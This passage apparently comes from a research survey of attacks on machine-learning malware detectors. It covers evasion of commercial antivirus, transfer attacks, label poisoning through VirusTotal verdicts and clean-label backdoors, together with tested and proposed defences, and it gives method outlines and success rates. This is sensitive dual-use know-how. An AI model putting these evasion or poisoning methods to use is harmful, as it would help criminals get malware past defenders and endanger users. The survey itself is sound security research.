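A daily limit of a few hundred queries would hardly hinder this attacker. However, the targets were research models working alone, and the attacker needed enough labelled apps to train a substitute model. The researchers also ran the attack using feature changes they had calculated in advance for each code fragment, so the success rate does not account for failures that might occur when building and running the altered apps.

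Researchers have also misled commercial products, including ones from Cylance and Kaspersky. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, ran a much broader test on eleven antivirus products for Windows, ten of them commercial. The attacker could see only each product's verdicts. Two general-purpose methods, guided by substitute models of the products, evaded detection 9.43% and 20.87% of the time on average. The researchers then used a method that first works out which parts of a file each product relies on, and it succeeded 83.78% of the time.

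The large difference comes from how the products recognise malware. For 93.26% of the malicious files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 byte positions, often because those bytes formed part of a signature. General-purpose methods mostly add harmless-looking material and do not change these bytes. Such additions may mislead a learned classifier that weighs thousands of features, but a signature still matches. Results on research classifiers can therefore be a poor guide to products, which may resist the usual attacks and still have weaknesses that research classifiers lack.

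To achieve this, Yang and colleagues needed roughly 6.7 million scans for each product, because they trained their models of the products on about 100,000 malicious files and finding the decisive bytes took about 67 scans per file on average. The scans took about two seconds per file in total, and the products imposed no limit on them. An attacker who installs a product on a spare computer could do the same, but an online service that counts queries could make it impractical. The knowledge gained from the scans stayed useful, as the average evasion rate had fallen by only about seven percentage points after seven months of updates to seven of the products.

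The test covered only static scanning, so cloud checks or behavioural monitoring might have caught many of the altered files. The researchers checked only 48 altered programs to see whether they still worked, and 44 did. The 83.78% figure is strong evidence that attackers can defeat these products' static scanning, but weak evidence of how many customers' computers they could infect.

Querying is also risky for the attacker, because the test files may reach the companies whose products the attacker wants to evade. Disconnecting the test computer stops an installed product from uploading them, but then the attacker learns nothing about the cloud checks. Yang and colleagues suggest that companies vary the patterns a product uses, update signatures more often, and return unpredictable verdicts on the kinds of damaged files that probing tends to produce. They did not test these ideas, and some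 could reduce accuracy or slow the product down. Unpredictable verdicts would especially inconvenience ordinary users whose files happened to be damaged.

### Practising on a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters a file until it misleads a substitute model, then sends it to the real target, hoping that it misleads the target too. The target doesn't receive a series of failed attempts, so limiting queries or detecting probing can't help the defender. But the attacker gets no chance to correct a file that fails.

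*REPLICANT* compared the two approaches using the same attack program and substitutes. Files that evaded a substitute also evaded the target 43.3% of the time without further changes, while the program achieved 78.8% with up to 20 submissions. Transfer from a research classifier to commercial products can be much worse. Košťál and Jureček cite earlier results for one of their tools, AMG, which evaded the EMBER classifier 53.84% of the time but commercial engines on VirusTotal only 2.31% of the time on average. Random changes of the same kinds evaded the commercial engines 11.65% of the time, so what AMG had learned about EMBER did not help it evade them.

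Nasr and colleagues used transfer attacks to test whether Google could protect Gmail by running a different version of Magika from the one it had published. Simply retraining the model from a new random starting point helped against an attacker with a single substitute, who succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the actual model. But an attacker who trained enough substitutes and looked for changes that misled all of them did almost as well as one who had the actual model.

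Hiding which parts of a file the model reads made the attack even harder. Still, an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different guesses about those parts could succeed more than 90% of the time. Querying the real system with test files ruled out some guesses and reduced the number of substitutes needed. These well-resourced attackers knew the training method, had about 20 million files from similar sources, and could train many models.

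### What defences cost

The defence Google adopted for Gmail relies on a secret key. Before a file reaches the model, the system scrambles its bytes in blocks of 16 using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten rounds. The scrambling spreads the effect of each changed byte, and an attacker without the key cannot reproduce the model's input. More rounds would protect the model better but destroy the patterns it uses to recognise file types. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

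With the scrambling in place, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with different keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The earlier attacker changed 13 bytes and succeeded 90% of the time, but had access to the exact model, so the difference reflects both the scrambling and the loss of white-box access. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the key, or could query the live system very many times, could still succeed. Changing many bytes at random also sometimes worked. The defence removes the advantage attackers gained from Magika's publication, which is a narrower aim than making the model robust.

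Adversarial training is a more general method. The defender attacks the model, adds the altered files to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains the model. Nasr and colleagues tried this on Magika and rejected it. Training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, a loss that would affect a great many attachments at Gmail's scale. Training against 15 bytes reduced accuracy to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

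The Android detectors in *REPLICANT* gained more from adversarial training. After 15 rounds, a white-box version of the attack succeeded against them 9.9% of the time, and a different white-box attack 16.3% of the time. But their average F1 score on the first month of new apps fell from 80.4% to 74.8%, a substantial loss for detectors that were already not very accurate.

This protection depended on what the attacker could change. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors against half of the available code fragments. Attackers succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when they could use all the fragments. Li and colleagues found a similar limit with their Windows detector, and allowing larger changes during training did not reliably help. Real attackers can find new kinds of change, so a company would have to keep retraining its detector.

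Routine retraining can also undo the protection. When the researchers updated the hardened Android detectors with new apps to keep up with drift, the success rate of an attack prepared in advance rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly altered malware to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary updates. The attack program did not adapt to the updated detectors, though a persistent attacker would.

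Some researchers look for a mathematical guarantee instead. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, use randomised smoothing, in which the classifier judges many randomly disturbed copies of a file's feature list and the majority decides. If the majority is large, a small change to the original list should not overturn it. They calculate how large a change the verdict can withstand as

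R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the random disturbance and p is a cautious estimate of the share of disturbed copies that would receive the majority verdict. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns that share into a distance. In the example, the classifier labels 90 of 100 copies malicious, σ is 0.3 and p is about 0.78. R is therefore about 0.23, and no change to the feature list smaller than that should alter the verdict.

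The smoothed classifier was as accurate on ordinary files as the undefended one (99.81% against 99.75%), but its guarantee covers very little. One of the EMBER features is the file's size in bytes, so unless the defender rescales the features, adding a single byte moves the feature list by at least 1. The guarantee also may not hold as stated, because its formula comes from a proof about random noise on every feature, whereas Giri and colleagues set some groups of features to zero and add noise to only part of the rest. The benefit is hard to judge from their test on real files, because the tool they used to rewrite malware barely affected the undefended classifier, which still caught 99.80% of the files. The two classifiers differed clearly only when Giri and colleagues also added artificial noise to the features.

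*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) bases a guarantee on the kind of change an attacker makes instead of its size. Criminals who buy malware without its source code can easily add material to it but find it difficult to remove anything. The paper therefore combines 40 features that additions can only increase, such as the number of sections, with a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If the classifier detects a program, it will also detect every version made by adding to that program, however much the attacker adds. Many common features are unsuitable because additions can lower them. For instance, adding text to a file can reduce the proportion of any byte value that the text does not contain.

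Several detectors were compared by running eight attacks on 200 malicious files, with a limit of one minute per attack. The table gives each detector's ROC AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one (50% for guessing).

| Detector | ROC AUC | Resistance to the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, EMBER features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
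| Random forest, only EMBER features that sample attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, the 40 chosen features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic neural network, the 40 chosen features | 69.0% | 100% |

The monotonic network has a guarantee, but it is far too inaccurate for practical use, and the guarantee does not apply to attackers who have the source code, since they can remove features as well as add them. The random forests seem like a better choice, although their resistance has only been shown in tests and might not hold against new attacks or with a longer time limit. The loss of accuracy may also be larger than it appears, because ROC AUC averages over all false positive rates. A product has to work at a very low one, where a difference of two or three points could mean many more missed files.

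These defences also require more computing time. Giri and colleagues' classifier processes 50 copies of each file, and *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* puts the overhead of earlier smoothing methods at 4 to 22 times the normal computation. Its own method runs the slower checks only when the classifier is uncertain, which reduces the overhead to 1.76 times. Accuracy on unaltered files was 91.0%, almost the same as without the defence, and attacks still succeeded between 31% and 37% of the time. Those attacks altered feature lists without producing any files, so the rates may be quite different for real malware. The method also relies on altered files making the classifier uncertain, so an attacker could avoid the extra checks by finding a file that it classifies as harmless with high confidence.

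## Manipulating the antivirus verdicts used as training labels

An evasion attack ends once a detector misclassifies the altered file. But if antivirus engines misclassify such a file and someone trains a new detector on their verdicts, the new detector may learn the error and misclassify the original file too. The attacker has then put wrong labels into a training set without any access to it. This is dirty-label poisoning, unlike attacks whose planted files keep their correct labels.

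### From many verdicts to one label

VirusTotal returns a list of verdicts and leaves the decision to its users. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, gives the example of a file that 34 of 72 engines flag. Anyone building a training set has to turn that count into a label, usually with a threshold:

label = malicious if d ≥ t

Here d is the number of engines that flag the file, and t is a threshold chosen in advance. Some dataset builders label every file with d below t harmless. Others use EMBER2024's stricter rule, which labels a file harmless only if no engine flags it.

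Researchers have never agreed on t, the number of engines that must flag a file before it is labeled malware. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they handled the verdicts, 82 used a threshold, and 50 set it at one, so a single engine's mistake could get a harmless program labeled as malware. Two papers required 40 detections, and four required at least half of the engines. Thresholds remain the most common method, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025). *MH-1M* recommends at least four detections for Android apps, while Yang and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, say that about ten is common practice.

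The threshold t determines how many engines' verdicts an attacker has to change. To get a harmless program labelled as malware, the attacker needs t engines to flag it. To get malware labelled harmless, the attacker must reduce the number of engines flagging it to below t, or to zero if the builder follows the stricter rule. A low threshold therefore makes the first attack easier and the second harder.

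### Why a small edit can change the label but hardly affect the features

An antivirus verdict often depends on a few signature bytes, whereas a learned detector usually computes its features from much more of the file. Suppose an attacker overwrites 20 bytes of a 500,000-byte malicious program, and those bytes belong to signatures that several engines use. The signatures no longer match, so the engines may label the file harmless. But the frequency of any byte value has changed by at most 0.004 percentage points, and the file's size and number of sections haven't changed. A detector trained on this file therefore receives almost the original features with the opposite label. One such file may have little effect, but dozens of near-copies can train the detector to classify everything in that small region of the feature space as harmless.

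VirusTotal verdicts seem to depend on details that have little to do with what a program does. In *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made six kinds of change to 23,184 apps and gathered 971,000 scan reports over a month. Replacing an app's digital signature, which leaves its code unchanged, lowered their measure of maliciousness by about a quarter. They attribute much of this to engines that recognise a known app by the fingerprint of the exact file, and to checks on the signing certificate. When they built apps that load their malicious code only while running, just one engine identified them during a week of tracking. Few of the engines appear to base their verdicts on running the app.

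### Harmless Android apps with malicious labels

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes AndroVenom, a method of getting harmless Android apps flagged as malicious. The attacker takes a harmless app and adds a small file that many antivirus engines already recognise as malicious. The app never uses the file and behaves as it did before. The engines correctly detect a known malicious file, but a dataset builder who takes their verdicts to mean that the app itself is malware will mislabel it.

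This attack works well only if the antivirus engines scan the added file and the later detector's features leave it out. Lan and colleagues placed the file among the app's resource files, which three well-known methods of computing Android features ignore. They therefore assume that the target's features ignore resource files too. A company whose features covered them could train a model that associates the malicious label with the added file instead of with the rest of the app.

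The labelling step worked on the real VirusTotal. Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps, and all of them were flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 engines. They also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them, so the added file caused the detections. An average of 13 passes a threshold of four or ten, but not a threshold of 40. The naming tool AVClass consistently assigned the altered apps to the added file's family, so an attacker could also choose the family.

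Lan and colleagues simulated everything after the upload, partly because they did not want to contaminate other people's datasets. They chose TikTok as a target, produced slightly different versions of its feature list, labelled them malicious and added them to a training set of about 33,000 apps. They then tested five detectors, each with a different combination of model and features. When they added five versions, or 0.015% of the training set, four of the detectors flagged the genuine TikTok app as malicious in every repetition, and the fifth did so in 80% of repetitions.

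Those results are for a false positive rate of 1%, which is too high for many products. At 0.1%, two random forests still flagged TikTok in 80% and 90% of repetitions after five planted versions. The most accurate detector, which used gradient-boosted trees, never flagged it with five planted versions and did so every time only with 500. A linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000. Whether five files are enough therefore depends on the model and on the false positive rate its operator will accept.

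Lan and colleagues also tried to make the detectors worse in general, which was much harder. When they mislabelled 328 harmless apps, 1% of the training set, the gradient-boosted trees' recall at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 85.2% to 83.9%, a drop smaller than the usual variation between repetitions. A neural network's recall fell further, from 54.9% to 43.3%. Reducing the trees' recall to 71.8% took 6,575 mislabelled apps, a fifth of the training set. An attacker would find it far harder to get that many past a collector than a handful of versions of one app.

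### Thirteen engines and eight detectors

Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption about ignored files and tested both directions of attack on Windows programs. Their attacker knows nothing about the later detector and sees only the verdicts of antivirus engines. The attacker uses these to work out which few bytes an engine's verdict depends on, much as in *Breaking the Black Box*. Changing those bytes can make malware look harmless to the engine, and adding similar bytes to a harmless program can make it look malicious. The altered files are easier to produce than files for evasion because they only need to be scanned and collected, and do not have to run.

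The edits removed the malicious verdict from 90.96% of malware on average when targeting one engine at a time, and changed only about nine bytes per million. Making harmless programs look malicious worked on ten of the 13 engines, with an average success rate of 85.96% on those ten.

Yang and colleagues then used all 13 engines as a stand-in for VirusTotal, labelling a file malicious if any engine flagged it and harmless otherwise. This threshold of one is the hardest for an attacker who wants malware labelled harmless, but the easiest for one who wants a harmless file labelled malicious (defamation).

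The experiment targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. The researchers added up to 100 altered near-copies of each to the training set, with the labels the antivirus engines had assigned. They then retrained eight detectors from scratch and tested them on the original targets. The detectors used very different features, from byte statistics to images of the file. With 100 near-copies per target, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average: 96.66% of the malicious ones and 87.50% of the harmless ones. With five per target, the average was 56.25%. When the labels came from a single engine, the average with 100 near-copies rose to 97.92%.

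The paper describes this as a poisoning ratio of only 0.06% per target, which is easy to check. The full collection held 241,070 files, and 70% of it, or about 168,749 files, formed the original training set. Adding 100 files gives

100 / (168,749 + 100) = 0.059%

However, the 92.08% comes from an experiment that poisoned all 60 targets at once. According to the paper, this took 3.7% of the training set, slightly more than the 3.4% that the same arithmetic gives for 6,000 files. Roughly one training file in 27 belonged to the attacker, a much larger share than 0.06%.

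Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for the smaller figure. They also poisoned two targets separately, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 near-copies of either target, all eight detectors misclassified it. With five, four detectors misclassified WannaCry and six misclassified the Kaspersky program. So an attacker interested in one program may well need to poison no more than 0.06% of a training set this size, although two programs are few to generalise from.

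A company would probably not notice the damage in an ordinary accuracy test. The detectors' average F1 score was 97.43% without poisoning, and the attacks lowered it by at most 0.15 percentage points.

### The same attack on VirusTotal

VirusTotal has about 70 engines, far more than thirteen, so Yang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware files there. The average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.90 for the harmless programs and fell from 52.40 to 29.43 for the malware. The table shows the results of applying several labelling rules to those averages.

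| Rule | Altered harmless program (25.90) | Altered malware (29.43) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious at 1, 4 or 10 detections | Malicious, so the attack works | Malicious, so the attack fails |
| Malicious if at least half of 70 engines flag it | Harmless, so the attack fails | Harmless, so the attack works |
| First EMBER release: malicious above 40, harmless at 0 | Discarded | Discarded |

With the common threshold of ten detections, defamation succeeds, since 25.90 is well above it. The malware also stays above ten and keeps its correct label. The edits removed about 23 detections from the average malicious file, but the attacker would have had to remove more than 42 to get below the threshold. Under the rule that Joyce and colleagues used for harmless files, the attacker would have had to remove all 52.

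A threshold between 26 and 29 would not reliably stop both attacks. That range comes from average figures, but the rule applies to individual files, and an attacker could adjust the edits to suit a known threshold. Yang and colleagues estimate that edits aimed at all 70 engines would change only about 0.063% of a file, so they consider a complete reversal of the verdicts on malware possible. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. VirusTotal's query limits would also make it hard to find the relevant bytes for every engine.

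The attackers' incentives also favour defamation. An attacker who can alter malware until no engine flags it could distribute the altered version, provided it still runs, instead of waiting for someone to train a detector that accepts the original. Poisoning would help mainly if the learned detector still caught the altered version. An attacker who wants to block a rival's program cannot alter the copies that the rival's customers install, so teaching a detector to flag the genuine program is one of the few technical ways to get those copies blocked.

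### Whether anyone collects the files

Neither study tested whether the altered files would enter anyone's training set. Lan and colleagues simulated that step, and Yang and colleagues say that their results depend on it. A dataset builder with paid access to VirusTotal could download the altered files, but might filter them out or never select them.

The weekly near-duplicate filter that Joyce and colleagues applied to EMBER2024 would probably reduce 100 near-copies uploaded in one week to one or a few. An attacker who spread the uploads over the 52 weeks of the training period might get one copy a week past the filter, but each would still need to be among the files drawn at random. Even if all 52 were included, they would make up 0.002% of the 2.6 million training files, half the smallest share that Yang and colleagues tested. They could still do harm, because near-copies affect a small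 region of the feature space and their number may matter more than their share. Nobody has run the attack against this kind of filtering and random sampling.

A company that trains on everything it receives from VirusTotal would be much more exposed than one that uses VirusTotal's verdicts only to label files from its own customers' computers.

### How verdicts change and spread between engines

Labels from antivirus engines are unstable even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues used VirusTotal to rescan 14,423 Windows files, all initially new to the service, every day for more than a year. The 65 engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times, and more than two thirds of these changes were part of brief fluctuations, in which an engine changed a verdict and reversed it the next day. Engine updates accounted for about 67% of the changes. In another 15%, an engine gave different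 verdicts on consecutive days even though its version and update date were the same.

Combining the verdicts hides most of this instability if the threshold is sensible. With a threshold of one detection, the most popular in the survey and one of the least stable, 41.6% of the files changed label at least once during the year. Requiring two detections reduced this to 3.1%, and it stayed below 10% for every threshold from 2 to 31. At a threshold of 40, it was 30.2%.

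A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues scrambled the code of harmless programs with tools that legitimate developers use to protect their software. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. In this test, at least 95% of the malicious labels were correct only when the threshold was between 45 and 55 engines, and those thresholds missed around half of the malware. The test was small and all its malware was ransomware, but it suggests that some engines treat scrambled code as a sign of malware.

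The best threshold also changes with time. *Maat* (2020) compared thresholds on Android apps that people had labelled by hand, and found that the thresholds' accuracy fluctuated noticeably over only four months. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) traces part of this to VirusTotal dropping engines from its reports, including some that had correctly flagged malicious apps. *LAMDA* (2025), which updated the records of over a million Android apps, warns that old labels quickly become obsolete. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* reports that the output of automatic tools for naming malware families also changes over time, and that different tools often disagree about the same input.

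A threshold also counts each engine's verdict as independent. Zhu and colleagues found five groups, with 16 engines in total, whose verdicts were nearly identical over time. The six engines in the largest group agreed almost perfectly on 98% of the files. Some groups have an obvious explanation, such as a shared owner or a licensed engine. Other engines tended to change a verdict within a week after certain competitors did. They may be copying those competitors or, as Zhu and colleagues point out, reacting more slowly to the same outside source, such as a shared blacklist.

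Whatever the cause, the number of detections can exaggerate how many engines an attacker had to mislead separately. If all 13 detections of an AndroVenom app came from the 16 grouped engines, they could represent as few as four independent verdicts, one short of the five unrelated engines that Joyce and colleagues required. But even if the 25.90 detections of altered Windows programs included all 16 grouped engines, about 15 independent verdicts would remain, still above a threshold of ten. The groups date from 2018 and 2019 and may have changed, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a builder might count each group of related engines once.

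### Defences the researchers tested

Most existing defences look for training files that seem out of place. Yang and colleagues tried six, five of which removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class before retraining. The attacker's 3,000 files in each class made up less than 5% of it, so a perfect filter could have removed them all. With labels from the 13 engines, the attack still succeeded between 82.14% and 86.67% of the time on average, compared with 92.08% without a defence. When the labels came from a single engine, it succeeded at least 88.54% of the time.

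Some combinations did better. One filter, which removes files according to the model's error on them during training, reduced the attack's success rate against an image-based detector from 100% to 55%. The sixth defence split the training data into five parts, trained a model on each and combined their votes. This can help when only a minority of the parts contain planted files, but splitting 100 near-copies at random would put about 20 in each part.

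Lan and colleagues tested a defence that removes a training file if its nearest neighbours in the feature space mostly carry a different label. The attacker's files are one another's nearest neighbours and all carry the same wrong label, so the defence failed to remove many of them. In its stronger setting, the defence stopped the gradient-boosted trees from flagging TikTok at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but their recall fell from 86.8% to 69.3%. The defence also reduced the recall of one of the random forests from 58.9% to 12.1% even when there was no attack.

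### Defences they recommend but did not test

The other proposals concern how a company collects and labels files. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, so that a company can treat public uploads differently from its own trusted files. They also suggest identifying groups of very similar files and limiting their number or weight in training. This looks promising because both attacks depend on near-copies, but it would also remove real malware variants, which often resemble one another. An attacker could also make the copies less alike, which might weaken the attack, though nobody has measured by how much.

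Another option is to rescan files after a delay. This should help against malware labelled harmless, since engines often detect such files later, as they did with the 6,315 initially undetected files in EMBER2024. It may do little against defamation, because the altered program still contains the bytes that the engines recognise. Those engines may well keep flagging it, and others may adopt their verdicts. Rescanning also takes effort, because VirusTotal does not rescan stored files automatically, according to *Maat*, and it limits academic users' daily requests.

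For Android, Lan and colleagues suggest including resource files among the features and looking for apps with almost identical features but conflicting labels. They also mention that their changes to an app break its original digital signature. Antivirus companies could keep lists of legitimate developers' signatures, but these would protect only the unaltered app from a false verdict. Dataset builders might make better use of signatures by giving less weight to copies of well-known apps that someone other than the developer has signed.

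The most direct remedy is to check some labels without relying on the engines. Yang and colleagues propose sandbox runs or manual inspection for files with few detections, a count close to the threshold or a sudden change of label. Their defamation results show a gap in this plan, since a harmless program with about 26 stable detections may meet none of those conditions. A company would also need to check some files whose labels look secure. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes the labels for its Android malware from experts' technical reports. Some of its samples from the Gigabud family had no detections on VirusTotal, so every threshold rule would have missed them.

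## Planting files that change a classifier when it is retrained

Wrong labels can damage a classifier when it is retrained, but an attacker can also do this by planting harmless programs that everyone labels correctly. If the programs share an unusual pattern, the retrained classifier may learn to treat that pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and the attacker can then add it to malware. This attack is called a clean-label backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

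### What a planted file must survive

To retrain a classifier, a company collects, filters and labels files, then trains, validates and deploys a model. Most of the experiments below put the planted files directly into the training set, so they provide little evidence about collection or filtering.

An attacker can often get a file to the company easily, but may find it harder to make the company keep it. In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues point out that a company may discard uninteresting files because so much new software arrives every day. They suggest that an attacker plant harmless programs that the current product wrongly flags, since the company will want to correct those mistakes.

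The company may then filter out near-duplicates and files that look anomalous. This can remove planted files, because they need to have something in common to change what the model learns.

A harmless program with a trigger must still look harmless to antivirus engines when it is labelled. *RAMP* altered harmless programs until a detector scored them as likely malware, then submitted 200 of them to VirusTotal. The files averaged about half a detection each, and only 1% reached five detections. Even under EMBER2024's rule, which allows no detections, at least 48% would have qualified as harmless at the time of the scan. When the alterations used pieces of real malware, 97% of the files reached five detections and would have entered a training set as malicious.

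During training, the other files can weaken the effect of the planted ones. Experimenters often plant 1% of the training set, which is 6,000 files in a set of 600,000 but 100,000 in a commercial set of ten million. It is unclear whether an attack on a larger set needs the same share of planted files or only the same number.

Validation is unlikely to catch a backdoor, because companies normally test a new model on ordinary files, which a backdoored model handles normally. After deployment, the attacker has to release malware with the trigger while the model is still in use. A later update can remove the backdoor. D'Onghia and colleagues removed simple backdoors by retraining the models on a small set of clean files.

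### Teaching a detector to trust a pattern

Severi and colleagues were among the first to attack malware classifiers in this way. Their trigger is a small set of features with fixed values. To choose the features and values, they used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for one file among the file's features:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is a baseline, and each other term is one feature's contribution. A positive contribution pushes the file towards a malicious verdict, and a negative one towards a harmless verdict. Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how much the model relies on it.

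One version of the attack sets influential features to values that are rare or uninformative to the model. Few ordinary files have these values with a different label, so the trigger is strong, but the planted files stand out. A stealthier version uses only combinations of values found in real harmless programs.

Severi and colleagues tested both versions on the first EMBER release, with 600,000 labelled training files. In the first test, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. When the attacker put an eight-feature trigger in 6,000 harmless files, a model built from gradient-boosted trees caught fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the trigger, down from all of them before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network needed a larger trigger, and still caught about 5% of the malicious files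 carrying a 32-feature one.

Real attackers have much less freedom, because most EMBER features pass through a hashing step that makes them hard to control. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that they could edit independently in a working program. Their tests of defences used those 17 features and 6,000 planted files. The stronger trigger got about 44% of the marked malware past the tree model, and the stealthier one got about 17% past it. They report that planting twice as many files restored the attack to roughly its original strength.

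The researchers also tried to build real files that carried the trigger, using 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs for each model. Up to 75% of the harmless programs could carry it, and adding it did not change how two antivirus products labeled any of them. Malware was harder to modify. Some programs were already larger than the file size the trigger required, and only 61% to 66% of those that received the trigger still behaved maliciously in a sandbox. At most 47% of the malware could carry the trigger and still work. This limit matters less to attackers who write their own malware, since they can design it around the trigger.

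The attacker must know which features the detector uses, but needs to know less about the model. When Severi and colleagues designed the 17-feature trigger on a different type of model from the target, about 45% of the marked malware still evaded the trees and 43% evaded the neural network. They also tested a weaker attacker, who also had only a fifth of the training data and used the stealthier trigger. This attacker reduced the trees' detection of marked malware by about 11% after planting 1% of the training set, and by about 40% after planting 4%.

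The attack also worked on other file types. When planted files made up 1.5% of the training set, a PDF classifier caught 21% of the marked malware on average, and when they made up 2%, an Android classifier caught 43%.

### Stronger triggers that filters miss

Severi and colleagues tried several filters on the poisoned training set. The most successful was Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for unusual data points. It removed all 6,000 files with the stronger trigger, but also more than 11,000 of the 300,000 ordinary harmless files. It found only 204 of the 6,000 files with the stealthier trigger. In both cases the filter examined only the 32 features that mattered most to the model, which helped the defender. When it examined every feature, it found about 1% of the planted files.

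Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* that an attacker no longer generally has to give up much of a trigger's strength to get it past a filter, contrary to what the earlier results suggested. As in the earlier experiments, their planted files made up 1% of the training set and they used gradient-boosted trees, but they also tested newer data. The table shows their results for 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, averaged over three runs.

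| Values in the trigger | Success with random harmless programs | Success with malware-like harmless programs | Planted malware-like programs that Isolation Forest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Combinations typical of harmless programs | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Uninformative values that occur together | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |

The choice of programs made the largest difference. An ordinary harmless program already looks harmless, so the trigger does little to help the model fit its label. If a program resembles malware but is labeled harmless, the trigger helps much more. The method in the last row of the table, introduced by Utomo and colleagues, is almost as strong as the rare values and much harder to filter out.

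The experiments changed only numerical features and did not involve building any programs. To find suitable programs to plant, an attacker would need to know the detector's features and have access to enough harmless software that resembles malware. Some of that software might also be wrongly flagged as malware and lose its harmless label.

### A backdoor for one malware family

A backdoor that protects all malware also helps the attacker's competitors, and it changes the model more than the attacker needs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, designed a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own family. The trigger is supposed to work only in combination with features that the family's files already share. The attacker looks for a trigger that minimises

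5 × L(own family) + L(other malware) + L(harmless files) + λ × (size of trigger)

Each L measures the model's error, from the attacker's point of view, on files that carry the trigger. The error is low if the model classifies the attacker's chosen malware family as harmless and everything else correctly. The last term favours small triggers. The weight of 5 means the attacker would rather protect some other malware by accident than lose protection for the chosen family.

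The researchers used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016 and planted about 100 harmless apps, or 0.1% of the training set. They tried ten target families and counted only malware that an unpoisoned model would have caught. Depending on the family, 74% to 98% of its apps carrying the trigger evaded the poisoned model, compared with 9% to 66% of other malware carrying it. The backdoor was least selective for families whose common features also appear in much other malware. For the Airpush family, doubling the weights on both malware terms raised the evasion rate from 74% to 91%, but also raised the rate for other malware from 12% to 42%.

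These results assume an attacker who has the whole training set and a local model of the same design as the target. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time for one family, but only 75% and 49% for two others. Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested a defender who had caught earlier members of the family, by adding two thirds of the family's unmarked apps to the training set with correct labels. At least 88% of the marked apps still evaded the model.

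In another test, the researchers limited the trigger to features they could add by copying code from harmless apps. They had suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. With the side effects of that code included, the attack succeeded 79% to 93% of the time for the same three families.

The main advantage of protecting one family is that the backdoor is harder to detect. The researchers tested this with MNTD, a detection method that trains thousands of models, half of them with random backdoors, and learns to tell the two groups apart. Its ROC AUC was 0.96 for distinguishing models with an ordinary Android backdoor from clean ones, but at most 0.56 for the selective backdoors, which is barely better than guessing.

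The training and test apps came from the same period to exclude the effects of drift. A real attacker would want to protect future versions of the family, and the trigger might work less well if the features it relies on had changed.

### Networks that read raw bytes

The detectors in the previous experiments use features that people designed. Others learn features from a program's raw bytes, and at first these seemed harder to backdoor. D'Onghia and colleagues tested two neural networks of this kind, MalConv and AvastNet. They trained each on 500,000 programs, then updated it with about 64,000 more, including some harmless programs with a fixed sequence of random bytes added.

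The attack mostly failed on MalConv. Even when planted files made up 30% of the training data, the network missed only 8.5% of malware marked with the same bytes. After an ordinary update, it would have missed about 4% of unmarked malware. AvastNet missed up to 39% of marked malware, but the rate rose and fell unpredictably as the researchers planted more files. When they instead planted malware labeled as harmless, both networks missed about 90% of marked malware, and their accuracy on ordinary files fell by several percentage points.

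D'Onghia and colleagues suspected that the networks discard the random bytes at a stage that passes on only the strongest signals from a file, so they designed triggers that produce strong signals inside MalConv. An attacker with a complete copy of the network needed to plant only 32 correctly labelled files to get all 4,000 malicious programs carrying the trigger past it. Without the network's parameters, an attacker who knew a fifth of the original training data had to plant 3% of the training data and succeeded 38% of the time. An attacker who knew none of the original data had to plant 9% and succeeded 32% of the time.

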